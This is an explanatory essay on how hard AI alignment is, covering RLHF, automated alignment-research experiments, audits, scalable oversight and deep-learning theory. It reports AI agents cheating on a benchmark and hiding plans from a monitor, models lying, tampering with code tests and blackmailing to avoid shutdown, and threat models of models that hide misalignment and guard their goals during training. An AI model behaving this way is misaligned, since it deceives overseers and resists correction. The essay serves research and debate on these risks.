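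The same limit applies if AI systems do the research. Dearnaley suggests that a data centre full of fairly well-aligned AIs of near-genius ability might contribute millions of person-years of alignment work in a few years, leaving people to plan and check it. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) explains why those person-years might produce less progress than expected. However many engineers join a robot factory, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, make them and test them, probably several times. Training runs also contain calculations that have to wait for earlier ones. Copies of one AI tend to share biases too, and Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

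However, Trammell also thinks that a lack of researchers and resources has usually been the bigger obstacle. He expects the limits on dividing work to matter most when the number of researchers grows extremely fast. Hiring is more likely to still help in a field of about 1,100 people.

### What each mark would recommend

If alignment is trivial, existing training methods are nearly good enough. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that the main risks would then be misuse, automation and shifts in international power, and that research should focus on those.

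If alignment is at the steam-engine mark or somewhat beyond it, the obvious recommendation is more money for the kinds of research people already do. Dearnaley wants the field to grow by 50% a year instead of about 20%. He calculates that five years at the faster rate would quadruple the total work done, taking alignment from 10% done to 40%. By the same calculation, the field would reach 100,000 person-years in seven or eight years, compared with almost 13 at the present rate. This would help a great deal, but he would like to be finished within five years.

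*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that money might not be enough even in that case. In 1769, Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes, which no earlier steam engine had needed, and he is said to have driven it into a wall. Steam safety took fairly little labour partly because engineers could learn from accidents like this and from thousands of burst boilers. If developers of superintelligence must avoid even a first crash, the steam figure is too low for them.

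If alignment is as hard as Apollo, ordinary growth would be too slow. At 50% a year, the field would need about 16 years to accumulate 3.5 million person-years of work, and would employ over a million people by the end. Going faster would take a large public programme. Apollo cost about $200 billion in today's money, which Dearnaley considers affordable if building superintelligence safely requires it. Hubinger's priorities for the work include understanding what happens inside networks, overseeing AI systems that are smarter than their overseers, and deliberately training misaligned models to practise on. But a government can buy an Apollo programme only when the theory exists. The same money could have built many rockets in 1650, but nobody knew the physics needed to aim them.

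If alignment is like P versus NP, the field needs more time more than it needs more researchers. Dearnaley says that clear evidence for this mark, or for "impossible", would make an enforced pause the only rational course. Anthropic says that in a "near-pessimistic" scenario, the world might put its efforts into safety research and halt AI progress in the meantime. If alignment is impossible, the halt would have to be permanent. Yudkowsky's view fits a temporary halt, since in the list that MIRI published he does not claim that any of the difficulties would be unsolvable for human science given a century and unlimited retries.

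Clear evidence may come too late to be useful. Anthropic warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists. A government that waits for proof before halting development could therefore act too late, but halting without proof may mean giving up years of benefits to solve a problem that funding could have solved.

Governments and donors don't have to settle this question before funding a search for missing ideas. All the early rocket pioneers together did about as much work as today's AI safety field does in three or four months. Donors could increase the number of agent-foundations researchers from eight to eighty and hardly affect anything else, though the larger group might not find the idea any sooner.

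## Has deep-learning practice already supplied a working paradigm?

A field does not need to search for a missing idea if it already has one that works, but its researchers sometimes don't notice that it does. In an online discussion of AI safety, one researcher cited deep learning as a field that had already solved its central problems, and another replied that many people in the field had not recognised this. Alignment could be in the same position, because the large AI companies now share methods for training systems that mostly do what people ask.

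### What would count as a paradigm?

Thomas Kwa reads Kuhn as saying that a paradigm is a proven approach to solving problems. It wins because it solves a few problems that rival schools already consider urgent, as Franklin's theory did when it explained the Leyden jar. Kwa therefore advises alignment researchers to find out which problems other schools care about and solve some of them in their own way. He names five researchers whose schools they could ask, including Soares, Christiano and Jan Leike.

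John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks that because the field has no shared "frames", or basic ways of seeing the problem, researchers must put a lot of effort into explaining their own frames, tools and strategy to one another. He expects this to spread ideas and eventually create a paradigm. Kwa objects that talking until everyone accepts some average of their frames doesn't produce a paradigm. They disagree less than it sounds, since Wentworth calls explanation only a necessary step, and Kwa accepts that researchers have to develop a frame before they can use it to solve anything.

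Wentworth and Kwa would still recognise success at different moments. Wentworth could see progress once researchers from different schools can state each other's problems and use each other's concepts, even if nobody has solved any of the problems. Kwa would wait until a sceptic from a rival school admits that somebody has solved a problem the sceptic cared about. Kwa's standard is harder to meet and closer to what Kuhn meant by an exemplar. A common language, such as the planning researchers' STRIPS formalism, is not enough to meet Kwa's standard.

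### Christiano's bet on known methods

In November 2016, Christiano argued that alignment researchers should focus on what he called prosaic AGI, an AI that can replicate human behaviour and is built without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He put the chance of such an AI being built at more than 10%. It would probably learn by reinforcement learning, in which engineers reward a system for the results of its actions.

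Christiano did not claim that anyone knew how to align it. Engineers could reward a system for something easy to calculate, such as profit, but they had no way to make it carry out people's wishes. He imagined a company run by a very capable system of this kind. The company might sell better and cheaper products, but it might also manipulate governments and extort its competitors, and its shareholders would benefit only as long as they controlled the hardware and the reward. Researchers had several ideas for doing better, but he said they would need more good ideas before they knew what experiments to run.

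He thought researchers should start anyway, and argued that waiting for the details would gain them little. Suppose the right approach to alignment depends entirely on some unknown detail of the AI's design. Researchers can work on the most likely possibility. If its probability is p, their work will be useful with probability p, so knowing the detail in advance would make them at most 1/p times as productive (four times, if p is a quarter).

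By the same reasoning, it really is too early to start when p is practically zero, as it would have been for tenth-century philosophers studying the safety of the Saturn V. In 2016, by contrast, Christiano argued that researchers already had a rough idea of what the machine might look like. MIRI's researchers thought that aligning such a machine was probably infeasible. Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that a problem is unsolvable, because it requires ruling out every possible solution. If someone did show it, he added, people would at least know that they had to rely on coordination to prevent a catastrophe.

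Ngo, who is otherwise critical of what followed, writes in *What just happened?* that Christiano's intuition has proved correct. Companies have come much closer to AGI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence.

### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was the first widely used alignment method. Engineers usually apply it to a language model in four steps.

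1. They take a model that has learned to predict text, and train it further on good answers that people have written.
2. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and people say which they prefer.
3. The engineers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score.
4. The language model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

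In step 3, engineers usually assume that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The chance is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A is one point ahead, and 88% when A is two points ahead. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the choices people made.

In step 4, the engineers subtract a penalty if the language model drifts too far from where it started. Without the penalty, it tends to produce odd answers that the reward model overrates and people would dislike.

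RLHF supplied something like Christiano's missing ingredient. People can often recognise a helpful answer even though nobody can write a formula for one, and the reward model turns their judgements into a number that a computer can calculate millions of times.

In 2022, OpenAI published its results for InstructGPT, a family of language models trained in this way. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The models are long obsolete, but there is a good case for calling the result an exemplar. DeepMind used RLHF to train its chatbot Sparrow, and Anthropic used it to train its first assistants. Ngo quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, as saying that he had not expected the method to work on Sparrow because it "seemed too easy".

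The result falls short of Kwa's standard. It solved a problem that people who wanted useful language models considered urgent. Soares had asked for a way to make an enormously powerful computer reliably pursue a single goal, and a preference for one chatbot's answers over another's does not directly bear on that problem.

### Ten failures and their fixes

Researchers have since turned much of alignment into well-defined puzzles, and an experiment published in August 2026 shows how far this has gone. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study done through a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, tested whether AI systems could solve such puzzles.

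They chose ten kinds of failure that other researchers had already built tests for, including sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief), deception, power seeking, making claims that a source doesn't support, and complying with disguised harmful requests. For each kind, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small model with 2 to 7 billion weights. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results. An AI monitor checked the code for shortcuts, such as copying the behaviour of a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored it. The agents shared their results and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

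The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. If a model passes 40% of a test before training and 70% afterwards, the method has closed

(70 − 40) / (100 − 40) = 50%

of the gap. Each failure had between three and five tests, and the agents had to raise the geometric mean of the scores. A method that closes half the gap on two tests and none of it on a third gets an ordinary average of 33% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent could not win by mastering one test and ignoring the others.

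For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains persisted when Chen and colleagues applied the selected methods to models up to 4.7 times as large. The gains also mostly held up in Petri, an auditing program in which one AI plays out scenarios designed to tempt another into misbehaving. The methods largely preserved the models' knowledge, mathematics and ability to follow instructions, which were the only capabilities tested.

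Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, to each spend up to eight hours on their own method. The researchers' ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea for each of the seven after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people 20%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The people submitted an idea once and could not revise it after seeing the result, while each of the agents' figures is the best of about 150 noisy attempts.

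How the agents worked matters more to the question of a paradigm than whether they won. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a technique from 2023. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, a family of methods closely related to RLHF. Starting from a human researcher's idea made no difference. Removing the survey of earlier research lowered the sycophancy score from 29.4% to 20.7%, though this compares only two runs. This looks a lot like normal science, because the agents had established puzzles to work on, published solutions to adapt and a standard test of success. In 2016, researchers could not have written instructions for such work, let alone given it to a machine.

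Agents can work this way only on failures that somebody has already noticed and learned to measure. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which companies now use to make models more capable. A version on Anthropic's research blog has the bolder title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's more cautious title describes the work better.

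The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, they resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance, but in some they built training data that imitated a test or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor. None of these attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues note that the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Within about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 examples, Sonnet 5 raised the model's score on a Petri audit to 65%. The version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72%. But the early version had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the score on that same audit.

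### How well aligned are current models?

In early 2025, Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, was nervous enough about alignment to write an internal memo. Several models that companies had trained heavily with reinforcement learning had lied or tampered with the tests meant to check their code. By January 2026, when he published *Alignment is not solved*, he was more optimistic than he had ever been. In automated audits like those described above, the models Anthropic released in September and November 2025 did much better than those from May, and OpenAI's and Google's models also improved.

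Leike thinks the most important lesson is that simple measures work. For example, earlier models often blackmailed people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Anthropic added training examples and prompts aimed at this kind of behaviour, and from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards the behaviour almost disappeared.

A model could also score better by learning to recognise an audit. Leike's team investigated this in Claude Opus 4.5 and removed a set of training data that they found made the model much more aware of being tested. The resulting model was less aware of tests and also less misaligned. If the progress had come from recognising audits, one would expect it to look more misaligned. This is good evidence about one model from one company, and Leike says he can't speak for the others.

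Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard University who also works at OpenAI, is less satisfied. The graphs in his *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) show his impressions, not data. He thinks models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but not fast enough to keep up with the growing harm a failure could do. They still exploit flaws in their goals, give way to determined attackers and are sometimes dishonest. He also doubts that alignment is missing "one clever idea", and so directly rejects the comparison with mechanics before Newton. He expects progress to come from many rounds of experiments and from finding ways to turn more computing power into more honesty and better monitoring.

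Barak thinks the best news so far is that alignment kept improving after people could no longer supervise models reliably. Developers can use models to monitor other models because there is little sign that models collude or secretly pursue their own plans. If that changed, he says, even measuring their alignment would be hard.

This seems to contradict Leike, who says people can still read and understand what models produce. Both could be true if Barak means that models produce too much for people to check, while Leike means that a person could follow a particular piece of work if they checked it. In that case, the good news is about the quantity of work to check, and it applies less to work that nobody could follow however long they spent on it.

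Some people have changed their plans or their estimates of the risk. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. These are personal judgements, and 5% would still be a terrible risk, but they matter because both men had worked on the problem and had reasons to take it seriously.

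### The cases nobody has met yet

Evan Hubinger is positive about current models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he says he would probably trust the values that Claude 3 Opus would reach on reflection over those of an average person. But he thinks developers have so far met only the easy versions of the problems that worry him.

In early 2024, he listed three ways training might produce a dangerously misaligned AI and estimated the probability of each becoming catastrophic. The first was that learning to predict text would produce one without any further training. He gave this 5–10%, and has since lowered it to 1–5% because much larger models have shown no sign of it.

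The second, at 10–15%, was that reinforcement learning would accidentally strengthen a bad "persona", one of the many characters that a language model can imitate. This has happened, but the personas have been easy to catch because they often wrote out their bad intentions in the reasoning that models produce before they answer. Hubinger expects this to change as models get stronger. A model can imitate the villainous AI of a science-fiction story, or it can imitate its best guess at how a real superintelligence would behave. He argues that training discards the second kind of imitation in a weak model, which does it badly, but rewards it in a strong model, which does it well. Unlike the science-fiction villain, which threatens blackmail, a persona closer to a real superintelligence would avoid giving itself away.

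The third, which Hubinger considered the most likely at 20–25%, comes from training AI on long projects in the real world, such as running a business for profit. An AI that does this well has to gather money and influence and protect itself. Enough of this training might give it lasting goals of its own, and it would then have a reason to behave well during training to keep those goals from being changed. Its goals could then be almost anything, since training corrects only behaviour. Companies had done little training of this kind when Hubinger wrote in 2025, so that year's good results are almost no evidence about the danger he considers largest.

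Developers may not have long before they meet the harder versions. OpenAI says on its website that if AI development continues on its current path, the systems of the next few years are likely to bring jumps in capability at least as large as earlier ones and to drive more and more of their own development. The statement's author worries that nobody is prepared for the consequences and calls for "extreme caution". OpenAI says it will hold off on further scaling if necessary while it keeps looking for technical solutions to alignment.

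### Did alignment become a licence to build?

Ngo complains that prosaic alignment gave people a respectable reason to build more powerful AI. RLHF made language models pleasant and useful, as any company trying to sell them would have wanted. He sees very little difference between this engineering and what a far-sighted person interested only in capabilities would have done.

Ngo gives examples from the three companies where he thinks this happened. At OpenAI, researchers joined a project to let a model browse the web partly because they expected a model that could look things up to be more honest, and OpenAI later developed ChatGPT from that project's code. At DeepMind, the researcher who pushed hardest for large language models had come from OpenAI's safety work. Anthropic presented its first paper as tackling alignment directly, but Ngo points out that its researchers were building a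 capable assistant to have something to align.

He also criticises the argument that faster progress now is safer because it leaves less room for a sudden jump later. Different people used it to defend faster work on algorithms, investment and public awareness, and he thinks that together they left hardly anything to slow AI down. Christiano has defended his decision to work on RLHF at OpenAI. He thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had simply trained it on examples of good conversations. Ngo finds this hard to believe and cites the InstructGPT result as evidence against it.

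The methods could still work even if Ngo is right about all of this. Researchers can use a productive paradigm for something harmful, and Ngo himself says he isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world. His history does weaken the evidence from higher ratings and satisfied customers. People also rate a model more highly when it becomes more capable, so these results can't show by themselves that alignment has improved.

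Christiano and others justified RLHF as a first step towards scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people supervise AI whose work they could not judge unaided. Ngo's more damaging claim is that the next step more or less never came, and that companies instead let AI systems take over more and more of the rating. Leike admits that his team made little progress in 2025 on tasks that are both difficult and hard to score, even though much of its oversight research was about them.

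### From systems people can check to systems they cannot

Suppose an AI proposes a complicated plan for running a company, and the company's lawyers have to check whether it is legal. If they can follow the plan, they can mark its mistakes, and engineers can train the AI on their corrections. Otherwise, training on their ratings will reward plans that look legal, even if they aren't. RLHF, benchmarks and audits all rely at some point on a person or a test that can tell good behaviour from bad. They might work well only while people or tests can make that distinction, much as the steering fins in the rocket dialogue work well only at low altitude.

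Leike thinks nobody has to make this leap in one step. Developers only need an AI that is about as good as people at alignment research and can be trusted to do it. They can check its work because alignment research is their own field. If people could eventually work out how to align a superintelligence, so could that AI. He also expects each model to differ only a little from the last, so safeguards can develop along with the models. Barak does not want to rely on this plan, because companies will keep using AI for increasingly dangerous tasks while they wait for AI to solve alignment.

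One participant in an online debate about this plan objected that it assumes the hard part is already done. To hand the problem over safely, people would have to be able to tell sound research from research that only looks sound on a quick reading, and they would have to know that the AI's more powerful successors will stay aligned too. The participant considered those two problems the core of aligning a superintelligence.

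The more hopeful participant asked whether the same would be true of handing the work to another group of humans. People often trust experts whose work they can't check because they have seen those experts show good judgement elsewhere. This is a fair point, though people have had a long time to learn when other humans deserve trust. Even this participant thought that careful use of current methods might reduce the risk of handing over to a superintelligence to about 25%, or perhaps lower.

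A commenter on Leike's essay raised a different problem. Science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, but copies of one model tend to share their biases, as Trammell also pointed out. The copies also use judgement in everything they do, including choosing which results to plot and which oddities to report, so nobody can isolate the doubtful parts of their work and check only those.

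Passing an audit is also weaker evidence of alignment when misaligned models are better at hiding their misalignment. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose we are 50% confident that a model is aligned before the audit, and that an aligned model passes 99% of the time. If a misaligned model would pass only 5% of the time, a pass should raise our confidence to 95%. If misaligned models become good enough at hiding to pass 90% of the time, the same pass should raise it only to 52%. Nobody knows how often a model that hides its misalignment well would pass today's audits.

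Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the experiment that comes closest to testing whether current methods carry over to AI smarter than its supervisors. A weak model stands in for the human supervisors, and a stronger one stands in for the smarter AI. The strong model learns from the weak one's imperfect answers, and the experimenters measure how much of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's potential it recovers. For example, if the weak model gets 60% of the questions right and the strong model could get 80% with perfect teaching, a strong model that gets 70% has recovered half the gap.

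Two human researchers spent a week on this and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on it for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%. The copies had developed their methods on chat tasks. The best method also recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, but the second best made the coding results worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its real training system, the method produced no statistically significant improvement.

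The result on Claude Sonnet 4 should carry the most weight because it is the closest to how companies would use such a method, although Anthropic tried only one idea and scored it simply. The experiment also leaves out two difficulties of the real problem. The experimenters had the correct answers and could tell how well each method worked, but supervisors of a superhuman AI could not. A superhuman AI might also try to exploit its supervisors' mistakes, and there is no sign that the strong model in the experiment was trying to do this. The AIs doing the research did try to exploit the experiment. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and told the strong model to ignore its teacher and give that answer. Anthropic caught this because its staff could understand the trick.

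Leike's side would have a much stronger case if researchers fixed a method on one generation of models, predicted how well it would work on the next, and were right without changing the method. Someone else would have to judge the results, using information that the method's designers did not have. For instance, a second team could give some of the models a hidden goal. Hubinger recommends work of this kind on what he calls model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately misalign in order to study them. Several successes in a row would be hard to dismiss if the gap between the supervisors and the models kept growing.

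The sceptics need evidence too. If they explain every good result by saying that the models were still weak, no result could prove them wrong. They should say which kind of training they expect to break current methods, and then show it happening in a laboratory. Hubinger does the first by tying his largest worry to training on long projects. Researchers could take the small models that Chen and colleagues improved, train them on tasks that reward gaining resources, and see whether the old failures return or become harder to detect. Neither side can test a system far beyond human ability before somebody builds one, so some extrapolation will remain.

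### Problems, methods, standards and theory

Shared methods are the part of a paradigm that deep-learning practice has supplied best. All three companies in Ngo's history used RLHF, and AI developers now test models with automated audits and use training to remove the failures they find. The methods are so well established that an AI can learn them from published papers and extend them overnight.

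Researchers also share many problems. They disagree about how dangerous sycophancy or deception is in a chatbot, but they recognise the same failures and use the same names for them. They even broadly agree on the hardest problem. Leike and Hubinger, who work at an AI company, and the pessimists at MIRI all say that nobody knows how to align an AI much smarter than people. But this is also why deep-learning practice does not yet pass Kwa's test. Most of the problems solved so far are not the ones critics thought were urgent, and the people who solved them agree that the urgent one is still open.

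Standards of success are in a worse state. Researchers have a reasonable procedure for handling a failure they have already described: improve the model's results on several tests at once, check it on a test kept secret, and then have an auditor examine it. They don't agree on how much they can infer about the next model from a pass. Leike calls automated auditing the best measure available but very imperfect. A commenter on Barak's graphs argued that companies will keep training against whatever misalignment they can see, so their models will come to look aligned whether or not they are.

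Practice has supplied very little explanatory theory. Chen and colleagues found that the choice of training objective mattered more than the choice of data, but they found this by restricting each in turn, not by deriving it from a theory. Leike says of his team's lack of progress on tasks that are hard to score, "We don't really know why". Hubinger says the field still needs, among other things, a science of generalisation that would predict a model's behaviour in new situations from its training. The engineers who improved Newcomen's engine had no theory of heat either, but they could measure how much water it pumped.

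## Is a theory of deep learning emerging, and would it serve alignment as mechanics served rocketry?

Some researchers think a theory that explains deep learning is starting to emerge. In April 2026, Simon, Kunin and twelve colleagues predicted in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that the theory would resemble physics, and proposed calling it "learning mechanics". They admit that theory plays little part in the daily practice of deep learning, and that engineers still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error.

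The name comes from a comparison with moving objects. Mechanics studies how forces move objects through space. A network in training also moves, through the space of all possible settings of its weights. At each step, the computer works out the gradient, which is how fast the error rises as each weight increases, and shifts the weights a little in the opposite direction:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient.

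The step size η, or learning rate, is a hyperparameter, meaning a setting engineers choose before training. Researchers know the rule for updating the weights exactly and can record every weight at every step, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. Simon and colleagues therefore think the obstacle to a theory is complexity, since billions of weights change at once and affect one another.

They point to five kinds of evidence that people can find order in this complexity:

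| Evidence | Example in deep learning | Counterpart in physics |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified cases that researchers can solve exactly | Networks stripped of their non-linear steps | The hydrogen atom |
| Limits that make the mathematics easier | Infinitely wide networks | A gas with infinitely many molecules |
| Simple laws found by measurement | Scaling laws | Kepler's laws of planetary motion |
| Theories of hyperparameters | Rules for adjusting the step size as networks grow | The Reynolds number, which indicates whether a flow will be smooth or turbulent |
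| Behaviour common to many systems | Image generators of different designs that draw nearly the same picture from the same random noise | Magnets and fluids that follow the same laws near a critical temperature |

### A network simple enough to solve

A very small example shows what an exact solution can teach. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, and has to learn to multiply by s. Its error is ½(s − ab)². With tiny steps, a changes at the rate b(s − ab) and b at the rate a(s − ab). If they start out equal, their product u = ab changes at the rate

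du/dt = 2u(s − u).

While u is small, it grows slowly, though faster if s is large. Suppose one part of a task needs s = 4, another needs s = 1, and both products start at 0.001. The network has half learned the stronger part after 1.04 units of time, when it has learned less than 1% of the weaker part. It has half learned the weaker part after 3.45 units. If each part had a single weight instead of two, the network would learn both at the same pace.

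Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that larger linear networks of this kind also learn the strongest patterns first. Realistic networks often learn simple patterns before complicated ones. This could matter for alignment because a network might learn a rough version of what its developers want long before it learns the exceptions.

### Predicting a model before anyone trains it

Scaling laws are the best-known results in the table. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted a formula to their results:

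loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. A loss of 2 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of e⁻², or about 14%. E is the part of the loss that no model could remove. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

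DeepMind already had a model called Gopher, with 280 billion weights and 300 billion tokens of training text. For Gopher, the formula gives

1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.99.

The cost of training is roughly proportional to N × D, so for about the same money DeepMind could train a model a quarter of the size on more than four times as much text. With 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives

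1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained this smaller model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on most tests. The prediction was useful and slightly surprising, because companies had been using most of their extra computing power to make models larger.

Nobody knows why the loss follows a formula of this shape, or what sets the exponents α and β. As Simon and colleagues acknowledge, no theory can reliably calculate them from the data and the network's design. They are also hard to measure. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to data they had recovered from one of Hoffmann's graphs, and found that β was 0.37 instead of 0.28 and E was 1.82 instead of 1.69. Their version still predicts a lower loss for Chinchilla than for Gopher, but it puts Chinchilla much closer to the lowest loss any model could reach.

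### Training at the edge of stability

For training stability, theorists can derive the important number. Suppose the error forms a valley, ½λx², where x is the distance from the bottom and λ is the curvature, which is larger for a narrower valley. The gradient is λx, so one training step takes the network from x to

x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x.

With step size η and curvature λ, each step multiplies the network's distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ, so the network approaches the bottom only if this factor lies between −1 and 1. If λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the bottom and lands farther up the other side. With a step size of 0.1, the curvature limit is 20. At a curvature of 15, each step multiplies the distance by −0.5, and the network soon settles. At a curvature of 21, each step multiplies it by −1.1, so a distance of 1 grows to 117 after fifty steps.

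In 2021, Jeremy Cohen, one of the fourteen authors, and his colleagues trained networks of several designs to recognise images and measured the curvature in the steepest direction. It rose during training until it reached about 2/η, the limit, then hovered at or just above that value while the error kept falling, though less smoothly.

A real valley changes shape as the network moves along it, which explains why training does not blow up. Suppose the error is ½yx², where training changes both x and the curvature y. The gradient with respect to y is ½x², so each step with step size η lowers the curvature by ½ηx², and larger bounces lower it more. If we start from x = 1 and y = 21 with a step size of 0.1, the bounces grow to about 1.8 over ten steps. By then the curvature has fallen to 19.9, just below the limit of 20 for that step size, and the bounces begin to shrink. In real networks, something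 keeps raising the curvature, so it stays near the limit.

Theorists have turned this idea into equations that closely predict the path of the weights in real networks. They have no comparable explanation of why the curvature rises or how it affects what the network learns. The pattern is also clean only when every training step uses all the data, whereas companies train large models on small batches.

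### Kepler or Newton?

Johannes Kepler announced in 1619 that the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun. He had found this in the data and could not explain it, but a rule of this kind can go a long way. The Moon takes 27.3 days to circle the Earth at a distance of 384,400 km. If Kepler's rule also holds for things that circle the Earth, a cannonball skimming the surface should take

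27.3 × (6,371/384,400)^(3/2) days,

or about 84 minutes. This matches the figure for Beth's cannonball, which came from the strength of gravity at the ground. But the calculation assumes that a cannonball and the Moon obey the same rule, and Kepler's data gave no reason to think so.

Newton supplied the reason. In a circular orbit of radius r, gravity has to provide exactly the acceleration that keeps the object turning, so GM/r² = v²/r. The time for one orbit is T = 2πr/v, and therefore

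T² = 4π²r³/GM.

Newton's theory explains the exponent in Kepler's rule and shows that the constant depends on the mass M. The theory also covers cases where the rule fails, such as a probe pulled by both the Earth and the Moon.

The scaling law is like Kepler's rule. Simon and colleagues list such laws alongside Kepler's, as regularities that people may later explain. The scaling law's constants are specific to one family of models and one kind of text, and the formula doesn't show where it will stop working. The stability limit is more like Newton's work, because its value, 2/η, follows from the training rule without any fitted constants.

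Theory has also extended to new cases in choosing hyperparameters, such as the step size used in training. Finding a good step size for a huge model by trial and error is too expensive, and the best value for a small model is usually wrong for a large one. By studying infinitely wide networks, theorists worked out how to rescale the settings so that the best step size stays nearly the same as a network gets wider. Engineers can then find it on a small model and use it on a large one. In an interview published by Imbue, the AI company that funds his research, Simon compares this to testing a small model of a bridge. He says the method was a breakthrough and that companies used it a lot.

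The forum post *Quick Paper Review* gives a less favorable view. It relays comments from deep-learning engineers that academic theory of this kind was not useful for large language models, and adds that people can also find the scaling rules by experiment or from a simple toy model. Neither side offers records of what companies do. Simon and colleagues concede that the mathematics of infinite width doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary widths.

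Another reviewer, whose research belongs to learning mechanics, noticed that deep learning reverses the usual order of discovery in physics. Physicists tend to find special cases first and the underlying law later, but the basic law of a network's motion is the training rule, which engineers wrote themselves. So the people who explained gases may be a better model for the field than Newton. They already had his laws for single molecules, and had to work out why a huge number of molecules produces a steady pressure. If this is right, alignment researchers already have the equation of motion that Beth's engineers lacked, but still need a way to get from it to the things they care about.

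### What an average leaves out

Learning mechanics aims to predict how networks behave on average, mostly through overall quantities such as the loss. Alignment researchers want to know what goals a network has acquired and what it will do in rare or new situations. If a model answers a billion requests a day and does something seriously harmful in one case out of a million, it gives a thousand harmful answers a day. Even if the loss is 10 points higher in those cases, which is enormous, the average rises by only 0.00001. The predicted difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla was more than 5,000 times as large. Two networks could also have the same loss but different goals, if both goals lead to the same behaviour on the training data.

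A commenter on the review compared neural networks to materials. Almost any collection of molecules behaves like a gas under the right conditions, so physicists can predict its pressure without knowing the details. But the point at which a piece of metal breaks can depend on small flaws in it. A network's loss may be predictable in the way pressure is, while its worst behaviour may depend on small details, as the breaking point does. Nobody has shown that a network's goals also depend on such details, but if they do, a better theory of averages won't predict them.

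Simon and colleagues say researchers can study deep learning at three levels, which they compare to physics, biology and psychology. They place a model's goals and personality at the psychology level and acknowledge that learning mechanics, the physics level, is the farthest from it. *Quick Paper Review* goes further, saying that learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding the algorithms inside any particular network, let alone of auditing that network. By that account, learning mechanics would not be a complete theory of deep learning even if it achieved everything its supporters want.

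The same commenter thought the missing theory might instead be about the structure of data, since theorists have developed sophisticated mathematics of learning and still struggle to say much about the most advanced models. The reviewer replied that a rock cannot generalise from any amount of data, so the learner must matter too. Simon and colleagues want both theories. For alignment, a theory of data could be the more valuable of the two, since language models learn most of what they know about people from text.

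Learning mechanics is currently more like Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation than like the theory of orbits. Engineers used the rocket equation to calculate how much fuel they needed for a given speed, and companies use scaling laws to estimate how much data and computing power they need for a given loss. Neither shows how to steer the rocket or the model. Results like scaling laws help companies build more capable models sooner, but so far they have done much less to help align them. Simon expects the separate results to combine into something like a full theory in the next decade or so, which may be too late if powerful AI arrives in a few years.

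### Does interpretability already have a paradigm?

Simon and colleagues hope to close the gap by joining their theory to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a trained network do. Interpretability researchers often assume, for example, that each concept a network uses corresponds to a direction in the space of its neurons' activity. Learning mechanics might show when this is true and why training produces it. Simon and colleagues compare this to how evolution explains anatomy. In return, interpretability researchers would give the theorists puzzles to explain.

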